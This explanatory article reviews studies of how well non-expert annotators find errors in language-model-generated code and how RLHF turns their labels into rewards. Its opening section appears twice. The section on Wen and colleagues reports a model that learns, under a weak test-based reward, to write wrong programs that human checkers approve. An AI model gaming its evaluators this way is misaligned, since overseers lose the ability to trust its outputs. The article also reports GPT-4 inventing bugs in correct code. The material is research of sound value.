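# Can non-experts find the errors in code written by language models, and how should the annotation task be designed?

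## What does annotating errors in generated code involve?

Large language models write programs from descriptions in ordinary language, and some of those programs are wrong. Error annotation means reading such a program and recording where it goes wrong, by line, by passage or in a written comment. Annotators do this for pay or as an assignment, and developers use their labels to measure a model or train it further. Many annotators do not program for a living, and it matters whether their labels are good because training uses a great many labels and experienced programmers are scarce and expensive.

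### A faulty function

*Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation* (Wong and Tan, 2025) illustrates the task with a short Python function that should return the highest common factor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both.

```
1  def hcf(a, b):
2      while b != 0:
3          c = a
4          b = a % b
5          a = b
6      return a
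```

`a % b` means the remainder when a is divided by b. Euclid's method repeatedly replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, remainder) until the remainder is zero, which leaves the answer in a. For 12 and 8, the pairs should run (12, 8), (8, 4), (4, 0) and the function should return 4, but the actual steps differ.

| Moment | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 8 | – |
| After the first pass through the loop | 4 | 4 | 12 |
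| After the second pass | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The function returns 0 for 12 and 8, so anyone who runs it and knows that the answer is 4 can notice the failure without reading the code. Nearly any other test would also reveal the error. Line 5 makes a equal to b on every pass, and the loop stops only when b is zero, so a must be zero too. The exception is a call such as `hcf(7, 0)`, where the loop never starts and the function correctly returns 7. An annotator who tried only that case would approve the program.

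Locating the fault takes more work, because the annotator has to follow the values and see that line 4 overwrites b before line 5 copies it into a, so a never gets the old value of b. Wong and Tan's repair changes line 3 to `c = b` and line 5 to `a = c`. Another repair works just as well. It keeps line 3 and changes the next two lines to `a = b` and `b = c % b`. Line 3 is wrong and line 4 is fine under the first repair, and the reverse is true under the second. So the question "which line is wrong?" can have more than one right answer, even for a function this small.

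Explaining the fault is a further ability, since a person can locate a fault without being able to explain it. Someone who marks one of the six lines at random has a one in three chance of choosing a line that Wong and Tan changed, with no idea why it is wrong. Noticing, locating and explaining are worth treating separately, because a person may be good enough at one for a developer's purposes and very bad at the others.

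### From a label to a training signal

What annotators record depends on the form the developer gives them. For the function above, the common forms would look like this.

| Form of label | What the annotator records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the whole program | "Wrong" | Where the fault is |
| Preference between two programs | The repaired version is better | Whether either program works |
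| Mark on each line | Lines 3 and 5 wrong, the others right | Why they are wrong |
| Written critique | "Line 4 destroys the old b before line 5 uses it" | How to turn the sentence into a number |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people's judgements score highly, and those judgements are usually preferences. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), records of human preference are used in place of a formula for what users want from a model, because nobody can write one down.

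*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a general language model on good examples, which for code would be tasks paired with programs that solve them. Next, the tuned model writes several programs for each new task, annotators compare them, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which one the annotators prefer. Finally, the tuned model writes new programs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring programs more probable.

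The mathematics of the middle stage shows what a single label does. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score that the reward model gives to program $y$ on task $x$. Developers commonly assume what statisticians call a Bradley–Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

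and training adjusts the scores to make the choices that annotators actually made as probable as possible. Suppose the reward model currently scores the repaired function 2 and the faulty one 0. It predicts that an annotator will choose the repaired one with a probability of about 88%. If the annotator does, the scores barely need to move. If the annotator picks the faulty one by mistake, training pushes the two scores towards each other, about seven times as hard as the correct label would have pushed them apart. Scattered mistakes of this kind can wash out over thousands of comparisons. A shared habit, such as preferring code with tidy comments, will not wash out, and the reward model will pick it up as if it were what people want.

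In the last stage, the algorithm maximises the average of $r(x, y) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The first term is the reward model's score, which is [one number for each text](*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023)). The second is a penalty that grows as the code model $\pi$ drifts from a reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength. No human looks at the programs at this stage, and the score includes any systematic errors the annotators made.

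## What does annotating errors in generated code involve?

Large language models write computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language, and some of those programs contain errors. Annotating errors means reading such a program and recording where it goes wrong, by line, by passage or in a written comment. Annotators do this for pay or as an assignment, and developers use their labels to measure a model or train it further. Many annotators are not professional programmers. Whether their labels are any good matters in practice because training uses a great many labels, and experienced programmers are scarce and expensive.

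### A faulty function

*Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation* (Wong and Tan, 2025) illustrates the task with a short Python function that should return the highest common factor of two numbers (the largest whole number that divides both).

```
1  def hcf(a, b):
2      while b != 0:
3          c = a
4          b = a % b
5          a = b
6      return a
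```

The expression `a % b` gives the remainder from dividing a by b. Euclid's method replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, remainder) and repeats this until the remainder is zero. The number left in a is the answer. For 12 and 8, the pairs should run (12, 8), (8, 4), (4, 0), and the function should return 4. The function's actual run, shown next, is different.

| Moment | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
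| Start | 12 | 8 | – |
| After the first pass through the loop | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| After the second pass | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The function returns 0 when run on 12 and 8. Anyone who knows that the answer is 4 can notice the failure without reading the code. Nearly any other test would also reveal the error. Line 5 makes `a` equal to `b` on every pass, and the loop stops only when `b` is zero, so `a` must be zero too. The exception is a call such as `hcf(7, 0)`, where the loop never starts and the function correctly returns 7. An annotator who tried only that case would approve the program.

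Locating the fault is harder, because the annotator has to follow the values and see that line 4 overwrites b before line 5 can copy its old value into a, as the method requires. Wong and Tan's repair changes line 3 to `c = b` and line 5 to `a = c`. Keeping line 3 and changing line 4 to `a = b` and line 5 to `b = c % b` works just as well. So "which line is wrong?" does not always have a single answer, even for a function this small.

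Explaining the fault is a separate ability. Someone who doesn't know why the code is wrong can mark one of the six lines at random and still have a one in three chance of hitting a line that Wong and Tan changed. It helps to treat noticing, locating and explaining as separate abilities, because a person may be good enough at one of them for a developer's purposes and very bad at the others.

### From a label to a training signal

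What annotators record depends on the form the developer gives them. For the function above, the common forms would look like this.

| Form of label | What the annotator records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the whole program | "Wrong" | Where the fault is |
| Preference between two programs | The repaired version is better | Whether either program works |
| Mark on each line | Lines 3 and 5 wrong, the others right | Why they are wrong |
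| Written critique | "Line 4 destroys the old b before line 5 uses it" | How to turn the sentence into a number |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, and the judgements it learns from are usually preferences. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a model, so RLHF uses records of their preferences instead.

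*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure in three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a general language model on good examples; for code, these would be tasks paired with programs that solve them. The tuned model then writes several programs for each new task, annotators compare them, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which one annotators prefer. Finally, the tuned model writes new programs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring programs more likely.

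The mathematics of the middle stage shows what a single label does. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score that the reward model gives to program $y$ on task $x$. Developers commonly assume a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes in this role. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

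$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

and training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose the reward model currently scores the repaired function 2 and the faulty one 0. It predicts that an annotator will choose the repaired one with a probability of about 88%. If the annotator does, the scores barely need to move. If the annotator picks the faulty one by mistake, training pushes the two scores towards each other, about seven times as hard as the correct label would have pushed them apart. Scattered mistakes of this kind can wash out over thousands of comparisons. A shared habit, such as preferring code with tidy comments, will not, and the reward model will pick it up as if it were what people want.

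In the last stage, the algorithm maximises the average reward $r(x, y)$ minus a penalty, $\beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which grows as the code model $\pi$ drifts from a reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. No human needs to look at the programs at this stage. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the reward model returns a single number for each text. That number reflects any systematic errors the annotators made. Developers can check a reward model against human choices it has not seen. *BigCodeArena* (2025) does this with about 4,700 human votes on generated code.

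Other kinds of labels are used differently in training. Wong and Tan asked ten students to mark faulty lines, combined the marks, and used the share of lines judged correct as the reward, without a reward model. With lines 3 and 5 marked, the highest-common-factor function would receive four sixths of the full reward, although it fails on almost every input. Written critiques have also been used in training since at least 2023, when *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* appeared.

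Labels on passages can come from people who aren't working as annotators. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) took conversations between senior software engineers at their company and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding the opening requests, 20% of the replies were rejections and 3.5% were approvals. The team then trained a model to make the approved stretches of output more probable and the rejected ones less probable. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, was 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. This is good evidence that labels on parts of an output can carry useful information. It is weaker evidence about hired annotators, because the engineers had set the tasks and knew what they wanted.

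### Measuring an annotator

If Wong and Tan's repair is the answer key, lines 3 and 5 are the real faults. An annotator who marks lines 4 and 5 catches one of the two, so their detection rate, the share of real faults caught, is 50%. Their precision, the share of marks that land on real faults, is also 50%. Marking line 4 is a false alarm because that line is correct under this key, although the other repair shows how harsh that judgment can be. An annotator who calls the whole function correct makes a false approval.

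The same measures work for whole programs. Suppose 8 out of 20 programs are wrong, and an annotator rejects 6 programs, 5 of them correctly. The detection rate is then 5 in 8 and the precision is 5 in 6, with three false approvals and one false alarm. If the model is trained on these judgments, a false approval rewards it for broken code and a false alarm penalizes it for working code.

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is misleading for line marks because an annotator can score well without finding any errors. An annotator who marks nothing gets four of the six lines above right, and would score 98% on a fifty-line program with one faulty line.

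### What there is to find

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by what goes wrong. Functional bugs, where the program does the wrong thing, appear in 83% of the 126 studies in the survey's current version. Stability bugs, which include poor error handling, slowness and code that is hard to maintain, appear in 59%. Syntax bugs, which break the grammar of the programming language, appear in 48%. Smaller groups cover faults in test code and problems with memory, files and other system resources. Each percentage is the share of studies that report that kind of bug at least once, not the number of such bugs an annotator will meet.

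How an error comes to light matters more to annotators. Some errors can be seen by reading the code, and some are detected without anyone reading it. A missing bracket or an undeclared variable stops many programs from compiling (being translated into a form the machine can run), and the compiler reports the problem. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) includes 86,726 compilation failures and crashes, mostly from smaller or older models. It leaves out programs that run but give a wrong answer, because judging those requires reasoning about what the program was supposed to do.

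Many of the errors are in code that runs but does the wrong thing, which makes them harder for annotators to find. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026), wrong answers made up between 56% and 82% of execution failures across four models writing short algorithmic programs. Better models also make fewer of the mistakes a beginner could spot, such as code that will not build or has parts missing. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a test built from real software upgrades, used a language model to sort 3,603 failed subtasks by type. For Seed-2.0-Pro, a weak performer, 72% of failures were code that would not build or parts that were missing. For the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, 58% were code that built properly but behaved wrongly.

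Running the program exposes many of the remaining errors, provided the annotator picks a revealing input and knows the right output. Corner cases, the unusual inputs that a program fails to handle, are hard to find this way because the annotator has to think of trying them. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, give the example of a function that should recognise whether an address refers to the user's own computer. The generated version accepts `localhost` and two numerical addresses but not the machine's own name, so it looks correct and passes the obvious tests. Tambon and colleagues also asked 34 practitioners and researchers to rate how hard ten kinds of bug were to diagnose, from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard). Most kinds scored below 2, but missing corner cases scored above 3. The respondents worked with code-writing models, and several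 credited editors that check code as they type, so a low score doesn't mean that a novice looking at plain text would find the bug easy to diagnose.

Other errors are apparent only to a reader who knows the subject. Gao and colleagues cite a lease agreement with its sums in US dollars, which a model turned into a program that handled every amount in the cryptocurrency Ether. A reader who does not know what Ether is would have no reason to suspect an error. Professionals miss such errors too. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) gathered 212 changes to open-source software that developers had accepted and later had to repair, with a median gap of 88 days. In 129 cases, the test for the defect failed because the code gave a wrong result, without crashing. One change relied on a marker file that a popular tool, conda, does not create, which a reader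 could not learn from the code alone. When AI agents attempted the original tasks, between 6% and 25% of their attempts, depending on the model, both did the job and avoided the later defect. When told about the defect, they succeeded 91% of the time on average. The hard part was knowing what to look for, and this is probably also hard for an annotator who sees only a task description and a program.

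### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert is an annotator without professional programming experience in the language and subject of the program. This includes both people who have never written code and students close to graduation. Wong and Tan describe their ten students as ranging from beginners to experts, based on earlier coursework, but even the best of them may be non-experts by this definition. Whether someone is a non-expert also depends on the program, since two years of Python will help a student with the highest-common-factor function but hardly at all with the lease.

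Organisers turn to non-experts mainly because skilled annotators are scarce. Wong and Tan name the difficulty of finding enough of them as a limit on their own method, and the Qwen Team consider expert review faithful to what users want but impossible to scale. Careful work is also slow. Tambon and colleagues needed about 108 person-hours to classify 333 bugs, roughly 19 minutes each, even though they had a correct solution on hand and knew that every program was faulty. Developers also can't buy labels just once, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists among the main challenges the need to collect preferences on outputs of the model being trained. Automatic tests are the obvious alternative for developers who want to spend less.

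Error annotation also relies on an old hope that checking a solution is easier than producing one. This is true for the highest-common-factor function, where a person who could never have written the loop can still see that 0 is not the answer. But the Qwen Team argue that for today's coding agents, reliable checking is now harder than generating a plausible program.

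## How often do people notice that a generated program is wrong?

Researchers can test whether checking a program is easier than writing one by showing people programs already known to be right or wrong and counting their wrong verdicts. Few experiments do this with both generated code and people who resemble hired annotators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. In that study, ten students approved about 30% of one model's wrong programs. After the model was trained with rewards for passing simple tests like the students' own, they approved nearly half of its wrong programs.

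### Ten minutes and permission to run the code

Wen and colleagues first hired twenty students, mainly from computer science and electronic engineering, and had each judge ten practice programs. They dropped people whose answers looked like ChatGPT's, and people who carelessly wrote a test in the wrong input format and then blamed the program. The ten who remained all knew Python well, and some had done competitive programming, so they were near the skilled end of the non-expert range.

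Each student saw a problem from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic exercises, and a program that a model had written to solve it. They had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They could run the program on their own test inputs, but the interface blocked copying so that nobody could paste the code into a chatbot. Each problem had a hidden set of unit tests, 34 on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

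Each student's pay depended on whether the verdict was correct and how confident the student claimed to be. A right answer earned nine dollars at full confidence and four dollars at 75%. "Unsure" earned two dollars, as did a wrong answer at 75%, and a wrong answer at full confidence earned one. This rewards accuracy, but it also encourages students to claim full confidence even when they are doubtful. A student who is right with probability $p$ can expect $1 + 8p$ dollars from claiming full confidence and $2 + 2p$ from claiming 75%, so full confidence pays more on average whenever $p$ is above one in six. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. They reveal little about what the students believed and are less trustworthy than the verdicts.

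The programs came from two versions of DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters. The first was fine-tuned on correct solutions, and the second was that fine-tuned model after a round of reinforcement learning. Students did not know which version wrote a program, and nobody judged the same problem twice.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
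| Wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The detection rate for wrong programs therefore fell from about 70% to 52%. After training, the students' verdicts were not much more accurate than coin tosses. The share of programs they approved rose by 14 percentage points, although the share of programs that worked barely changed.

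Harder problems can't explain the rise in false approvals, because that row covers only problems that both versions got wrong (roughly 100 of the 250 in the experiment). Laziness can't explain it either, since the students spent slightly longer on the second version's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the average time for both versions was close to the ten-minute limit, so many students probably ran out of time, and a longer limit might have produced better verdicts.

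The students probably rejected many working programs too. Their overall error rate, 31.3%, is an average of their rates of false approvals and false alarms. Since the false approval rate was 29.6%, the false alarm rate should be a little above 31.3%. This is only an estimate, because Wen and colleagues calculated the two figures on somewhat different sets of problems.

### Why the errors became harder to see

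In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, students often judged a program by running simple tests on it. They wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers or long strings. There were too few human verdicts on code to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues wrote a rule that imitated the students' simple testing. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. They defined the simplest tests as those that the most programs from the first version of the model passed.

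The rule's two easy tests predicted the students' verdicts better than the programs' actual correctness did. The rule's correlation with the verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for correctness. The correlation between one student's verdicts and another's was 0.63, only slightly higher than the rule's.

The faulty highest-common-factor function, which is right only when the second number is zero, would have earned the full reward if the two simplest tests had been `hcf(7, 0)` and `hcf(3, 0)`. Reinforcement learning makes programs that pass easy tests more probable, even if they fail hard ones. The errors that survive are therefore the ones that easy tests, like those the students were writing, don't catch.

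Wrong programs from the first version of the model typically failed the first test that a student wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of a student's three to five tests, which the model had never seen. One program passed all four of a student's tests and convinced the student completely, yet it passed only 26.8% of the full set. If the four tests had been drawn at random from the full set, the chance of passing them all would have been about $0.268^4$, or one in 200, so the tests were too similar to count as four separate checks.

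The code also became harder to read. Wrong programs from the trained version had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated branching. In one pair of wrong programs, the students could easily find the mistake in the first version's code because it was in a separate function called `check`. The trained version's program had nested loops and was not divided into functions, so the students relied on tests instead, which the program passed.

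Many students began by scanning for lines that would fail at the edge of the data, and the trained model also wrote fewer of these lines. In an exercise about giving change to a cinema queue, for example, students quickly rejected a program that read the entries one or two places back in the queue without checking that they existed.

Wen and colleagues also ran the training with a reward that required a program to pass every test in the set. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the two-test rule. This suggests that the two-test rule caused most of the rise in false approvals, and that reinforcement learning does not by itself make code misleading.

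### How far the result carries

Although the paper is about human feedback, its programming model was trained using the two-test rule in place of human verdicts. A reward model trained on real verdicts would also reflect the annotators' other habits, some of which might make errors easier to see. The result shows what can happen when a reward copies a weak way of checking, but it is much less informative about the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF.

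The statistical evidence is also weak. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the trained version's programs. If each student had been equally likely to get better or worse, nine or more would have moved in the same direction about 2% of the time. But Wen and colleagues' own test, which accounts for the size of each student's change, gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the average rise therefore runs from barely above zero to about twice the estimate.

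Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?* and found further problems. Roughly a third of the programming exercises were too long for the training setup, so the model received them with the end cut off. The model could write no more than 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have encouraged dense programs. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that truncation and limited information are part of a realistic setting.

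The cuts are a flaw, but they probably don't account for most of the programming result, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if they did. False approvals rose far less in the run that rewarded passing every test, which presumably had the same length limits.

It is still unclear whether newer models show the same effect on code, because nobody seems to have repeated the programming experiment with human judges and a current model. Chandna and colleagues retrained a model only on the paper's other task, answering questions about a long story, and used no human judges. With a newer model, Llama 3.1, and revised prompts, they no longer found the reward rising while correctness fell. When the model could also read the whole story, its accuracy rose from 36% to 70%. The researchers still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Even without that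 incentive, stronger models may leave errors that are harder to see, as the failures in *RoadmapBench* suggest.

### Beginners reading short functions

Wen and colleagues' students had experience and could run the code. For beginners who mostly have to read the code, the best figures come from *Decoding Logic Errors* by MacNeil, Tran and colleagues (2023). They gave 964 students in a first-year course three short C functions, each with a single loop over a list of values. The students wrote down what they thought each function was for, then listed any errors, knowing that there might be none. Each function had one correct version and three faulty versions, each with one planted error.

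Students identified the error in 34.5% of the faulty functions. The rate varied little with the kind of error. Across the three functions, it was 30% for a wrong operator, such as a minus in place of a plus, 35% for a wrong expression, and 38% for a loop that runs past the end of the list. The programs were small, with one fault each, and the instructions told the students to look for errors. MacNeil and colleagues suspect that students would do worse in everyday work, when nobody has told them to look.

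The 34.5% excludes students who sensed that something was wrong but named the wrong thing, so the share who noticed a problem may be higher. The students also had to guess what the function should do from uncommented code, without a description. An annotator with a clear task description should find the task easier.

On correct functions, 92.8% of the students' answers were counted as right, but about three quarters of those were blank, which MacNeil and colleagues treated as "no errors". A blank could also mean that the student skipped the question. Without the blanks, the figure drops to about 77% overall and to 60% for one of the three functions.

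Working programmers can also accept incorrect assertions (statements of what should be true at some point in a program) more often than they reject correct ones. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, who judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%.

MacNeil and colleagues gave the same functions to two language models and got the opposite result. GPT-3 found 87.3% of the planted errors and GPT-4 found 99.2%, but GPT-4 labeled only 42.2% of the correct functions as error-free. In one correct function, it listed six "bugs", including a lack of comments.

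Newer models raise far fewer false alarms than those did. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six model reviewers asked for a plain verdict accepted about 1% of wrong programs and rejected 10.6% of correct ones. Many of the rejected "correct" programs turned out to have real defects, and on a set of programs with corrected labels, the reviewers wrongly rejected 3.7%. The programs differ from MacNeil and colleagues' functions, so the figures don't measure progress exactly, but the gap between these reviewers and first-year students is very large.

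The corrected labels also matter for studies of how well people find errors. If the answer key comes from unit tests, as it did for Wen and colleagues, some of the programs that people seem to have flagged wrongly may contain real errors that the tests missed.

### Reviewers looking for planted faults

Professional experience helps less than one might expect when the fault is an unfamiliar kind. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 people reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a Java program for managing employees' holidays. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The change contained a security flaw, but the participants knew only that the study was about improving code review.

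One version of the program inserted the user's input directly into a database command, so an attacker could enter their own commands. Textbooks cover this attack, called SQL injection. The other version let an employee buy a negative number of holiday days, which left the company owing them money. Both flaws come from failing to check user input and have similar fixes, but the reviewers were much better at spotting the SQL injection flaw. The holiday flaw resembles the missing corner cases that practitioners in Tambon and colleagues' study found hard to diagnose.

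After the first review, Braz and colleagues told the participants that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and let them look again. Many of those who had missed it now found it, but 60 people, or 41% of all participants, still did not. So part of the problem was inattention, which a warning can reduce, but many developers also failed to recognise the flaw when they were looking for it.

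An older experiment on paid security review found a similar limit. Thirty hired developers searched a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may just have been a greater willingness to report problems.

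People wrote the code in both of these security experiments, and reviewers might be more suspicious of generated code. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file and no tests. Human developers had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool.

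In a study by Khojah and colleagues, participants looked longer at passages labelled as model-written, up to 60% longer where the code was complex. The length of their eye movements, which the study uses as a sign of thoroughness, did not change. The files contained planted faults, but the study did not score who found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. Annotators who know they are judging a model's output would be just as suspicious, but these results give little reason to expect them to find many more errors as a result.

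*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of students and faulty AI code, measures a step that comes after noticing an error. It followed 917 students in an introductory C course who asked a model for programs. When the model produced a correct program, the system usually replaced it with a version containing a small planted bug. Students could run the code against hidden tests and see which test had failed, so they didn't have to notice the error unaided.

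In a study by Pădurean and colleagues, students edited the code directly more often after a planted bug than after an error that arose from their own request, and their next attempt succeeded more often. This is an encouraging sign of what students can do once something has shown them a failure. However, the comparison doesn't measure how often students notice a bug, and the researchers had warned the class that the model was likely to make mistakes.

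### Time, tools and the kind of error

The studies that do give detection rates differ in almost every respect.

| Study | Who judged | Time | Access to the code | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, before reinforcement learning | 10 selected students | 10 minutes per program | Could run it on their own tests | A model's own errors in hard exercises | 70% |
| Wen and colleagues, after | The same 10 | 10 minutes per program | Could run it on their own tests | Errors left after training on easy tests | 52% |
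| MacNeil and colleagues | 964 first-year students | A lab open for one week | Reading task | One planted error in a short function | 35% |
| Braz and colleagues | 146 people, mostly developers | Self-paced | Reading task | One planted security flaw | 59%, after a warning |

The detection rate was 35% without running the code and 70% among the students who could run it. Running the code may explain part of the difference, but those students were also more experienced, had passed a selection and knew what the program was supposed to do. None of these experiments varied the time limit or the permission to run code while keeping the rest fixed. Time alone clearly isn't enough, since the first-year students had a week to do the lab and found about a third of the errors.

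The evidence on how the kind of error affects detection is better, because two studies varied it on purpose or nearly so. Wen and colleagues kept the people, time and tools the same, and detection fell by 18 points when the errors were ones that easy tests miss. Braz and colleagues found a large difference in detection rates between a flaw with a familiar attack pattern and one without. The kind of error made little difference in MacNeil and colleagues' short functions, but all three kinds were ordinary slips inside a single loop.

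All of these people could program at least a little. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) covers people who could not, but they judged plain-language explanations of the code.

The quality of the labels depends on how many of the programs are wrong, as well as on the detection rate. Suppose that half of 100 programs are wrong and the annotators perform like the students in MacNeil and colleagues' study. They would reject about 17 wrong programs and 4 right ones, so more than 80% of their rejections would be correct. If a better model got only 10 of the 100 wrong, the same annotators would reject 3 or 4 wrong programs and 6 or 7 right ones. Only about a third of their rejections would then be correct, even if the remaining errors were no harder to see.

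## Can non-experts point to the faulty line?

Pointing to the faulty line is harder than judging whether code is correct. The fullest evidence on how well people do it comes from an experiment on code that humans wrote. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, Adriano and van der Hoek (2016) hired screened workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to find eight real faults in a set of short Java methods. Together, the workers located all eight, but they also flagged about three correct lines for every faulty one.

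### Eight methods and a failing test

The faults came from Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects, with the tests that expose them and the developers' repairs. Adriano and van der Hoek picked eight methods (Java's name for functions) of 7 to 78 lines, each with one fault confined to that method. The methods total 211 lines, of which 10 are faulty.

Workers answered questions about specific parts of a method instead of searching it freely. Software generated 129 questions from four templates, covering loops, conditionals ("if" tests), method calls and variables. A typical question asked whether the conditional between two given lines had a problem that might be related to the failure. Twenty-five of the questions were about code that contained a fault. Workers answered yes, no or "I don't know", rated their confidence and the difficulty, and wrote a short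 explanation. Twenty workers answered each question, for a total of 2,580 answers from 497 workers.

Next to the question, workers saw the method's code, a unit test that the method failed, and the failure message. One of the methods turns hours and minutes into a time zone. Its test supplies −2 hours and −15 minutes, and the method stops with the message "Minutes out of range: -15". The words "Minutes out of range" also appear in the code, just below the check that rejects negative minutes, so a worker could get close to the fault by matching text. An annotator who has only a task description and a program has no failing test or message to start from. The experiment therefore measures only how well workers locate a fault they already know exists.

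The workers had also passed a test, which required at least three correct answers to five questions about what a program would output if certain lines changed. Of the 1,698 people who took it, 648 passed. The pass rate was 57% among self-declared professional developers and 35% among everyone else. Those who passed reported an average of 7.8 years of programming experience, against 3.7 for those who failed. Others quit later, and 69 of the 106 who gave a reason said the work was too difficult. More workers quit when the methods were longer.

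By the paper's counts, nearly half of the 497 participants who stayed were professional developers. Many of the others were students or hobbyists who had passed the same screening. The results therefore probably overstate how well an unscreened group of non-experts could do.

### How single workers did

On their first three questions, professional developers and hobbyists were both right 71% of the time, graduate students 68% and undergraduates 66%. Because 104 of the 129 questions covered only correct code, a worker who answered "no" every time would score higher, at 81%, without locating any errors.

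Workers' ratings of how hard a question was predicted the quality of their answers better than their profession did. Undergraduates were right 83% of the time on the questions they rated easiest and 31% on those they rated hardest. Professional developers' accuracy fell only from 82% to 69%. Part of the undergraduates' drop may come from "I don't know" answers, which they and the hobbyists gave most often. Still, a student's rating of a question as very hard seems a good reason to give the label less weight.

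Confidence helped in the same way, although the size of the effect is uncertain. In one breakdown, workers were always correct when they were fully confident and found the question easiest, but only 48% of their answers were correct when they had middling confidence on the hardest questions. Another breakdown in the same paper puts accuracy on the easiest questions at 68% to 88%, depending on the worker's test score. These figures are hard to reconcile, but both breakdowns show the same trend.

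Workers also improved over the three questions in each task, which were all about the same method. Accuracy rose from the first question to the third at every working speed, and among the fastest quarter of answers it rose from 61% to 75%. Answers with very short explanations were right 56% of the time, compared with about 65% for the rest. No type of question was clearly harder than the others, but answers about conditionals became less accurate as the conditional got longer, perhaps because workers had to rule out more code before answering "no".

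### Three ways of counting the votes

Adriano and van der Hoek tried three rules for turning 20 answers into one label. They counted a fault as located if a rule flagged at least one question that covered it.

| A question is flagged if it has | Faulty code flagged (of 25 questions) | Correct code flagged (of 104) | Detection rate | Precision | Faults located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least as many "yes" as "no" answers | 13 | 6 | 52% | 68% | 7 of 8 |
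| More than five "yes" answers | 19 | 17 | 76% | 53% | 8 of 8 |
| One of the two highest "yes" counts for its method | 15 | 4 | 60% | 79% | 8 of 8 |

The detection rates are much lower than you might expect from the number of located faults, because several questions often covered the same faulty line and one hit was enough to count the fault as located.

An ordinary majority vote did worst at locating faults. On 12 of the 25 questions about faulty code, more workers said "no" than "yes". Comparing the answers across questions was more useful. A faulty passage that gets only eight "yes" answers out of 20 still stands out if the correct passages around it get two or three. The rule that selected the two questions with the most "yes" answers for each method used this comparison, and it raised the fewest false alarms. None of the rules gave more weight to better workers, which is another way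 to improve a vote.

Chance doesn't explain the result, because someone who picked two questions per method at random would locate three or four of the eight faults on average.

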